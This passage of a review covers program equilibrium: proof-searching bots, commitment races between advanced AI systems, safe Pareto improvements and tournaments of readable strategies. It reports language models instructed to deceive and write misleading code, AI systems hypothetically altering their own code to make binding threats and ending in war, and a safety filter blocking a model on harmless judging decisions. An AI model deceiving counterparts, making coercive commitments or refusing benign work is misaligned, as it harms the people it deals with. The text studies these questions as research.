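The two programs therefore always make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This holds for every limit k, even small ones, provided both programs have the same limit. Strictly, the proof covers only systems with this symmetry.

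### Proving that a search failed

Some matches remain unsettled because one program's move depends on the failure of the other's search. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, but that requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If both have a limit of k characters, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing.

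Such a proof may be longer than the search allows. For example, a program might search for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, so the proof would be wrong, which can't happen in a sound system. So the search fails and the program does defect, but no proof of this fits within the limit. Proving that this search fails must therefore take more characters than the search allows.

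Logicians do not yet know how much longer such proofs must be in general. DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot only if PA has a proof of about k characters that no proof of up to about k characters leads to a contradiction. Logicians know that these proofs cannot be extremely short, but not whether they can be as short as about k characters. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program paired with itself. The other 9 depend on questions of this kind.

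PrudentBot has the same difficulty, because it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. With unlimited searches, it can use PA+1 for this. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited searches exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. But nobody knows whether this version cooperates with itself or with DupocBot. It does if the necessary proofs fit within the limit, and otherwise both programs in each pair defect.

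### Do different cooperative programs cooperate with each other?

Players who choose their programs independently may pick different kinds. Oesterheld showed that DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another if grounded FairBot's probability of cooperating outright and PrudentBot's threshold are set suitably. Any two of them form a program equilibrium. The program that cooperates only with exact copies cooperates with none of the four.

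A short proof shows that DupocBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. Grounded FairBot therefore cooperates if PA proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem, PA does prove it.

CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. When the opponent is grounded FairBot, this implication follows directly from the opponent's definition, so the proof does not need Löb's theorem.

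A player can therefore choose any of the four without knowing which of them the rival has chosen. However, Oesterheld mostly set aside limits on proof length. The results for PrudentBot against the proof-based programs may not hold when all these programs have the same limit, because the results depend on the unsolved problem about failed searches.

### Are proofs about real agents out of reach?

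One practical objection is that the search takes far too long, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what their programs would do instead of running the searches.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorems do not depend on the order of the search. If both DupocBots try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer. But a search that starts with a particular proof is quick only against opponents whose code fits that proof.

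A more serious objection is that many real agents are large neural networks, which do not follow a short, readable rule that a proof could start from. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their small programs and such networks, and hope that research on how networks work internally will help close it.

DupocBot gives its opponents a reason to be easy to analyse. It defects against a cooperative program if the code is too complex for it to prove that the program will cooperate, so a player who wants its cooperation does better to submit a simple program. The player could also supply the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the shop example, the owner might set prices with a short price-matching rule instead of a neural network. The competitor would still have to check that the shop really used that rule.

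Another reply is that agents may not need certainty, though they still need a proof about the probability of cooperation. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is 0.9 and the limit on proof length is large enough, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

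The paper also suggests that the results could extend to agents that form beliefs without formal proofs, such as by machine learning. Such an agent would need to represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and how much computation they take. The paper argues that highly general reasoners would have these abilities, but it does not show that any trained system behaves like DupocBot.

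Levine points to logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It treats each statement as a stock whose price changes as new proofs appear, and requires that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits. An agent could use the price of "my opponent cooperates" to decide what to do before finding a proof. But the agent would lose FairBot's guarantee, since even a well-founded belief that the opponent will cooperate is sometimes wrong.

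## Theory: who gains when policies can be read

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who can read each other's policies can both gain. In Chicken, however, a driver known to make the best reply to any commitment gives the rival a reason to lock the steering wheel. If the rival does so, the driver swerves and gets a payoff of only 1.

If Column is such a driver, it would do better wearing a blindfold, as long as Row knew about it before locking the wheel. Locking the wheel would then not influence Column's choice, and if both drivers randomised as in the mixed equilibrium, each could expect a payoff of 1.5.

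Column can also lock its own wheel. Suppose each driver must choose to lock or wait without knowing the other's choice, and two drivers who both wait agree to swerve. A driver who locks gets 3 if the rival waits and 0 if the rival locks. A driver who waits gets 2 if the rival waits and 1 if the rival locks. These are the payoffs of Chicken, so the drivers face the same problem at an earlier stage. If q is the probability that the rival waits, locking is worth 3q and waiting is worth 1 + q, so locking is better when q is above one half. Two drivers who each think the other is 60% likely to wait will both lock, and both get 0.

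### Dividing 100 units

The same problem arises when two players each demand a share of 100 units. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. If Row commits to demanding 99 and Column sees this, Column can get at most 1, so it demands 1. But if Column has already committed to demanding 50 whatever Row does, and Row knows it, Row does best to demand 50 too.

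Now suppose Row doesn't know which kind of rival it faces. With probability q the rival accepts whatever is left, and otherwise it insists on 50. Demanding 50 gives Row 50 for certain, while demanding 99 gives it 99q on average. The extreme demand is better once q exceeds about 50.5%, and exploiting rivals becomes more profitable as more of them sensibly accept what is left.

Two players who both reason this way can end up with nothing. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify the other's commitment, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency may make such aggressive commitments more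 credible and so more attractive, although it also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, generalizes these cases to "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care how their present options came about. He argues that such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and also "cowards", because they give in to credible threats, even from someone who is only trying to exploit them. Reputation often protects them, because a child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, and so has a reason to refuse. But when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

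Here, an agent commits "first" if its rival knows about the commitment when choosing, whichever of them acts earlier by the clock. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace and gives way to the commitments it knows about. It may learn of a commitment without meeting the rival, by working out what such a rival would do. Thinking for longer is therefore risky, because an agent may conclude that its rival will insist on a large share, and its best reply is then to accept a small one. It can avoid this by committing before it has thought the matter through, and even before it knows who its rivals will be.

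Refusing to respond to commitments is itself a commitment, and it works only if the rival learns of it in time. Suppose Column adopts the rule "if you lock your wheel, I will go straight". If Row learns this before locking, Row has no reason to lock, but if Row has already locked, following the rule gives Column 0 instead of 1. Agents that want to protect themselves therefore have the same reason to commit early as agents that want to exploit others.

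In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two advanced AI systems each commit early to resisting bullies and punishing them heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently. One bases its definition on the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

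The two standards can conflict. Suppose Row can use all 100 units but Column can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for Row and 33 for Column. If Row insists on 67 and Column on 50, they get nothing, although each asks only for what it considers fair.

### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo considers the objection that capable agents would foresee such disasters and choose better commitments. He agrees that they would weigh the benefits of committing early against those of learning more, but argues that the incentive to be early will still make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, perhaps before they are wise. Each agent gains by committing early, even though the group would gain if they all waited.

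He also asks why advanced AI systems would fight over threats when people today seldom do. He answers that such systems could bind themselves more easily than people can, by altering their own code. They might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations. He adds that people do make brutal threats and get into damaging fights, especially where there is no authority to stop them. He hopes that any AI system foolish enough to join the race would be too foolish to be dangerous, but he would not count on it.

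Another objection is that an agent can refuse to reward commitments made to exploit it. Suppose Column considers an equal split fair and Row demands 60. Column can accept with a probability just below five sixths, so that Row expects slightly less than the 50 it would get by asking for half. Row then gains nothing by demanding more, however early it commits. Column still accepts most of the time, which avoids all-out conflict.

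But if Row has already committed, Column expects only about 33 from following this policy, when it could get 40 by accepting for certain. An agent that follows the policy anyway is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, so the example limits his argument without refuting it. The race is dangerous mainly among agents that give way, and the fewer of them there are, the less anyone gains by racing. Kokotajlo says he is not certain that the problem is big.

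The policy also depends on a standard of fairness. If Column can use only 50 units and considers 50 fair, it would accept Row's demand for 67 slightly less than three times in four. Negotiations would then break down more than a quarter of the time even though neither side meant to exploit the other, which is wasteful but much better than certain conflict.

### Would updateless agents escape?

Some decision theorists have hoped that updateless decision-making would remove the problem. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy in advance, using its initial beliefs, and sticks to it whatever it later learns. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $1,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads keeps its money, and so gets nothing on tails. An updateless agent pays on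 heads, because before the toss this policy is worth $450 on average.

An agent like this can make credible threats or refusals without a commitment device such as a locked steering wheel. If refusing to give in to threats was the best policy in advance, the agent will refuse even when giving in would now be better. Optimists expect sufficiently intelligent agents to settle on policies of this kind, under which a rival gains nothing by committing first or being cleverer.

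However, an updateless agent's policy is only as good as its initial beliefs. If an updateless driver in Chicken starts out thinking that most rivals will swerve for a committed driver, its best policy may be to go straight whatever it later learns. Two drivers who follow this policy will crash. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments all at once, and thinks that consequentialists have strong reasons to do it as soon as possible. On this view, becoming updateless is one way of racing to commit first.

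If the agent learned everything first and then decided which information to act on, its rival could still influence it, because that decision would depend on what it had learned, including the rival's commitments. Defenders of updateless agents reply that such an agent need not avoid information, because it can adopt a policy of learning and responding wherever that looks best in advance. But it must still decide in advance which information its actions may depend on, and it may decide wrongly.

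The dispute is therefore about whether capable agents would start with similar enough beliefs and ideas of fairness for their policies to be compatible, and neither side has a general proof. Optimists think that intelligence would make them similar enough. Sceptics answer that an agent which expects most rivals to give way has reason to be stubborn, and may not discover its mistake before it commits.

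### Giving commitments time to freeze

One proposed remedy is a shared system for registering commitments, with a delay before they bind. Suppose the delay is one minute. Row registers a commitment to go straight, and a second later Column, which has not yet seen it, does the same. They would crash if the commitments bound immediately, but the delay gives each player one minute after registering to cancel.

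Before then, each driver submits a hash of its final decision, and the decision is disclosed after the freeze. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages Row from showing Column its decision to pressure Column. A decision may depend on another player's decision only if that player's commitment freezes earlier. Row's commitment freezes first, so Column can submit "cancel my commitment if Row keeps its own", but Row cannot submit the equivalent. Row keeps its commitment and gets 3, while Column cancels and gets 1.

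This would prevent accidental crashes, but the first player to commit still gets the larger payoff. Column could also keep its commitment, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The greatest difficulty is preventing players from committing elsewhere, because a driver who can lock a real steering wheel has little reason to prefer a commitment that takes a minute to bind.

### Safe Pareto improvements

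A different approach leaves the contest as it is and makes conflict less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. In Chicken, it is hard to know which outcome to improve on. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an expected payoff of 2, but a driver who expects to win 3 by going straight will refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that drivers may also claim to expect a win even if they do not.

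Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, therefore looked for "safe Pareto improvements", changes that make nobody worse off however the original game would have turned out. The idea grew out of "surrogate goals", which Oesterheld first proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

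In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission and cannot predict what the commission will do. Each commission can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. An army is always worth having, because a country with one can invade a country without one, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the other country −5. So by default both countries arm, and if both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

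The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to choose only between demanding and refraining without an army. They also tell them to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war, for example by paying the commissions accordingly. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, but a clash no longer causes a war:

| Commissions' choices | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
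|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The instruction to treat a clash as war is essential. If the commissions used the countries' true payoffs, each would do better by demanding, regardless of what the other did, so both would always demand and get 1 each. A country that expected to get 2 by default would reject that. Under the actual proposal, it still gets 2 whenever it would have by default. Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

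The argument assumes that commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the rival does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful in practice, because it requires a commission that knows war is impossible to fear a clash as much as it would have feared war. The parliaments do not need an opinion about who would have won.

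Plain Chicken is harder because it has no harmless version of the crash to switch to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by adding an outsider. Suppose the payoffs are sums of money. Each driver writes down "straight" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices at the same time. If either wrote "swerve", both do what they wrote. If both wrote "straight", they swerve instead and get 2 each, but they give the total of 4 to the outsider, who has bought the right to it. This leaves each driver with 0, the same as in a crash.

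The outsider pays for this right in advance. If the outsider expects each driver to write "straight" half the time, the right pays 4 one time in four, so it is worth 1. The drivers split that payment, so each gets 0.5 on top of the usual payoff, whatever the outcome. In the mixed equilibrium, this raises each driver's expected payoff from 1.5 to 2. The drivers must not commit to a strategy before the sale, because an aggressive commitment would make a clash more likely and raise the price. The outsider must also be unable to influence their choices, and the drivers must not learn anything from the price.

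Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting players pay each other substantially increased how often safe Pareto improvements existed and how much they were worth. In a 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni calls such improvements an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, since they do not shift bargaining power or require agreement about fairness. But agents may not adopt them, and an agent can do so only before locking in an incompatible commitment.

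### Disclosing private information on conditions

Players can also fail to agree because one knows something the other does not. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which one country offers to divide a territory with another. If the second country rejects the offer, they go to war. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and if the second country's army is in fact strong, it rejects the offer and goes to war.

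The second country could prevent the war by letting inspectors in to verify its strength. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could then attack that place by surprise. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that reads the other devices before choosing what to do and whom to inform. The second country's device could admit inspectors only if the first country's device was bound to make an acceptable offer and not to attack. Their folk theorem shows that devices can sustain any possible outcome in equilibrium if it gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others punished it. No equilibrium gives payoffs outside this range. The earlier theorem for players with private information also required that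 nobody gain by lying about what they know. This theorem drops that condition because disclosure is verifiable.

If each country disclosed its secrets only after the other had, neither would ever start. The theorem avoids this circularity as copy-matching programs do, by having each device check only whether the others are the ones named in the agreement. If they all are, they disclose and carry out the agreement together. If one is not, the rest share information only among themselves and punish the deviator.

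DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version of grounded FairBot that doesn't rely on exact matches. It discloses its private information and cooperates if the others do. Carrying out the agreement may require everyone's private information, so a single program cannot end the chain of simulations by cooperating unconditionally. The programs therefore read a shared sequence of random numbers, which makes them all disclose and cooperate unconditionally at the same points. The chain is certain to end because two numbers in a row will eventually fall below the threshold e. The programs have no access to their depth in the chain, because a program that did might cooperate only in simulations.

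A deviator can gain a little from these moments of unconditional cooperation. The gain is at most (1/(1 − e)² − 1) times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when e is 0.01. A more practical difficulty is that a rival who reads a player's source code may also learn the player's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect one another inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything.

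### Which outcome the players reach

None of these methods determines how the players share the gains. When several safe Pareto improvements exist, the players may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments give the players more ways to divide the gains.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how programs can fail to agree even when they can read each other. In one example, two AI assistants must choose a time for their owners to meet. The first slot gives the owners 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both owners get 0. If each owner expects the other's program to yield to one that always insists on its owner's favourite slot, both submit programs that always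 insist, and the owners do not meet.

The proposed solution is renegotiation, in which the programs first compute what they would do by default and, if the result is wasteful, switch to an improvement that both accept, such as the third slot. An owner loses nothing by adding this step if nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. But if the two programs select different improvements, they fall back on the default and the original problem returns.

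DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Under their assumptions about what players believe, each player is willing to let the other have at least the lowest payoff the other gets in any efficient outcome. Offering more could backfire, because the rival might then hold out for it.

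This guarantees each owner 1 in the meeting example and each driver 1 in Chicken, where a crash gives 0. It guarantees nothing when two players divide 100 units, because a split that gives one player everything is efficient. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee cannot be raised in general, because players with unfavourable beliefs about each other may get only this minimum.

The folk theorems do not determine who gains either. If Row submits a copy-matching program that gives Row 60 of the 100 units, and Column submits one that gives Column 60, the programs' texts differ. Each program then punishes the other player by demanding all 100 units, and both players get nothing.

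## Tournaments and simulations with readable policies

The theorems show which outcomes readable policies can sustain, but not which policies people or machines will write when they have limited time and cannot be sure what the others will submit. Tournaments and simulations give some evidence about this, although each covers only a small set of policies.

### The source-code tournaments of 2013 and 2014

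In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong entered programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament where each program received its opponent's source code as input. They had to write the programs in Scheme, a programming language that many of them did not know well. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to choose its move.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reported 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's defected about 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

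A single round per pair is too little to rank programs that randomise. Three entrants submitted programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28 although they behaved identically. One forum member then ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, which changed the order:

| Entrant | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
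| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | Simulated its opponents, but almost always defected |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 | Defected at random about 80% of the time |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.4 | Simulated its opponents and tried to trick those that simulated it |
| So8res | 33 | 32.9 | Simulated its opponents, with many special cases |
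| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | Chose at random with equal odds |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | Chose at random with equal odds |

The random programs' clean sweep was therefore partly luck. But the new leaders tested their opponents and then nearly always defected, instead of using the results to cooperate with them.

Quinn's program probably gained from the way other programs tested it. Several entries tested an opponent by simulating it against a program that always cooperates, a test the rules had given as an example. Quinn's program passed because it cooperated with such programs. Entries that relied on this test would then cooperate, and Quinn's program would defect against them. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that simulated it twice might run out of time and get 0 points instead of 1.

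The more ambitious entries had other problems. One, a variation on PrudentBot, crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran simulations of its own. Simulating a random program was also unreliable, because it might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. The main problem was that entrants who wrote complicated programs had prepared for other complicated programs, and most of their opponents were simple. One entrant with a simple program also guessed wrong. He or she had simulated the strategies that people were discussing on the forum, found that unconditional cooperation ranked fairly high among them, and submitted it, but it finished near the bottom.

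The organiser of the 2014 tournament, who posts as tetronian2, replaced Scheme with Haskell and reduced the penalty for running out of time. Eleven programs entered. They could simulate each other but no longer read each other's code. They played repeated games, so they could also respond to an opponent's past moves, and a good score no longer depended on predicting the opponent from its policy alone.

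### Can language models predict a strategy from its code?

An entrant today could have a language model read the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well such models do this. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the Axelrod library, a public collection of Python programs. For each one, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to find the right answers.

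A model might recognise a well-known strategy by its name instead of following its logic. The researchers therefore repeated the test with comments and class names removed, and again with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string:

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
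| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names lowered the best models' scores by only a few percentage points, so these models were mostly following the logic of the code. Every model that the researchers tested with and without step-by-step reasoning did better with it.

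The models did worse on strategies that randomise, but some of these errors are unavoidable. A strategy with a 5% chance of defecting in each round has about a 60% chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so even a perfect reader could not be sure of the answer.

The benchmark task is easier than the one a player in a program game faces. The opponent always cooperates, so the prediction never becomes circular, and nobody wrote the strategies to mislead a language model. On the other hand, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

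### Language models that write programs against each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models play program games. Every player was a copy of Kimi-K2, but their instructions differed. Some had to maximise their own payoff, others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group had to use deception wherever it helped, including by writing code that would mislead a reader.

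Each match had ten stages. In every stage, both players submitted a program, and the programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each player could study the opponent's previous one and the results so far. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

The experiments used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players, each with their own colour, move around a grid picking up coins of both colours. A player gains one point for picking up any coin and loses two when the opponent picks up a coin of that player's colour. Players therefore cooperate by leaving coins of the other player's colour alone.

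The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents in either game. All three kinds of player scored highest against cooperative players, so the cooperative players were exploited, but only moderately. The plain payoff maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to classify how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. The cooperative players mostly wrote defences and occasionally copied the opponent's logic. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. One deceptive player in the Coin Game wrote a program that listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each, and chose the move with the best result.

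The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still adapted to their opponents, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. But the models adapted between stages, when they wrote new programs, instead of writing programs that analysed the opponent during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up close to tit for tat. Tit for tat works in a repeated game even when players can't read each other's code, so these results do not show how much readability contributed to cooperation.

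To see which instructions would succeed in the long run, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a type becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative players and of deceptive players were both stable, and the starting mix determined which type took over. The model used the average payoffs from the earlier matches, so the players did not write new programs as the population changed.

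### Strategies in plain language

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) argues that if a language model is going to summarise a program before anyone acts on it, the players could submit a description instead of the program. Glass tests this idea with nine short strategies written in English.

In each match, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and must either share them equally or keep them all. The recipient makes no choice. A language model reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself, which makes 81 decisions.

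Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so a player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v). A dictator who shares gets 3.43 instead of 4.11, and the recipient gets 3.43 instead of 0. Sharing thus costs the dictator 0.68 and benefits the recipient about five times as much. The total scores were:

| Strategy | When it shares as dictator | Score |
|---|---|---|
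| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative but not "overly generous" | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient follows a norm of reciprocal cooperation | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient's strategy would share with each other | 55.62 |
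| Intelligence | The recipient's choices depend on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

All seven conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Glass also looked for weakly dominated strategies, where some alternative does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Both unconditional strategies were weakly dominated, as were all the conditional ones except the top three.

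Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge for these results, and two other models repeated all 81 of its decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78, although a safety filter blocked Fable 5 on eight decisions, which another Claude model made instead. The disagreements were over borderline classifications, such as whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocal cooperation. The order of the top two players is not secure, because Mirror won by only 0.05 and changing one decision moves a player's score by at least 0.68.

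### How the judge settled the circular cases

When Mirror plays against itself, the rule allows both players to share or both to take, as when two players each commit to match the other's move. Two FairBots cooperate because a theorem guarantees that each will find the proof it needs, but no theorem applies to two Mirrors, whose policies are written in English.

Glass publishes the judge's reasoning for a match in which Mirror is the dictator and Universalizability the recipient. To apply Mirror, the judge asked whether Universalizability would share with it, which depended on the circular question of whether a population of Mirrors would share with each other. The judge decided that they would, reasoning that nothing in the rule favoured taking, that the strategy was "cooperative in nature", and that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate when they meet.

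Glass acknowledges that logic does not require this answer. He defends it as what anyone writing such a strategy would probably intend, and attributes the cooperation to the judge rather than to Mirror. The other two models made the same choice, but all three may have learned to associate reciprocity with cooperation from the same literature, so their agreement does not show that every judge would decide this way.

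If the judge had decided that two Mirrors take from each other, Universalizability would also take from Mirror, and Mirror would take in return. With Glass's payoffs, Mirror's score would fall to about 53.5, moving it from first place to fifth.

An author can avoid the problem by writing a rule that does not refer to itself. Chivalry checks how the recipient would treat someone who always shares, and the result does not depend on what Chivalry itself does.

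### Cooperative strategies that punish each other

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but they take from each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports Selfish by sharing with it. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so it takes from the coalition. The conflict resembles the earlier example of two AI systems that punish bullying but define it differently.

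Glass simulated populations in which successful strategies become more common. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes ended with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator at one third each, and Generous almost died out. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected Generous, while the coalition almost died out. Nearly everyone shared in both cases, so total welfare differed by at most 0.3% between them.

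These results depend on the dictator losing little by sharing. Glass found that cooperation prevails when sharing is worth more to each player than half of what taking everything is worth to the dictator, and Selfish takes over when it is worth less. With 60 units and his payoff formula, sharing is worth about 84% as much as taking everything. If every unit were equally valuable, it would be worth exactly half as much, and cooperation would have no advantage.

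### How much must a program know about its opponent?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let programs read all of the opponent's code, and Glass's judge read both strategies in full. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information the programs had. Their eight programs played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in the earlier sections. Four of them are DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and the other four simulate the opponent against fixed test programs.

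TitForTatBot, for example, simulates the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot. Quinn's program seems to have exploited the same kind of test in 2013. DupocBot avoids this weakness because it searches for a proof of how the opponent will treat DupocBot itself.

When the programs knew exactly which opponent they faced, there were three kinds of equilibrium, in which the players cooperated always, about 61% of the time, or never. The researchers then applied replicator dynamics to 1,000 populations that started with random shares of the eight programs. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

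In the other simulations, a program receives a probability for each of the eight possible opponents. The true opponent and programs similar to it get the highest probabilities. The researchers measured similarity in two ways, by how often two programs make the same move and by how alike their code is.

Two quantities then determine what happens, and the first is caution. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80% probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were certain. Suppose DupocBot assigns a 50% probability to its opponent being DupocBot, 35% to TitForTatBot and 15% to DefectBot. It would cooperate with either of the first two, whose probabilities add up to 85%, so it cooperates at caution 0.8 but defects at 0.9.

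The second is transparency, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. If H bits remain on average, transparency is 1 − H/3. It is 0 when the information doesn't reduce the uncertainty and 1 when it identifies the opponent. At 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

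At caution 0.8 and transparency 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency:

| Caution | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, similarity of moves | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
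| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The threshold is sharp partly because of the simulations' design. The probabilities change smoothly as transparency rises, but each program switches its move when they cross its caution level, and all the programs in a simulation have the same caution level. A population with mixed levels might change more gradually.

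Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the threshold marks only where cooperation becomes possible, and the evolutionary model explains why populations reach it. The results also rest on an assumption about two match-ups whose outcomes depend on how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved question. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but the single threshold disappears. Some cautious populations can cooperate at low transparency, fail to at a somewhat higher level, and cooperate again above that.

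### Learned policies that take another policy as input

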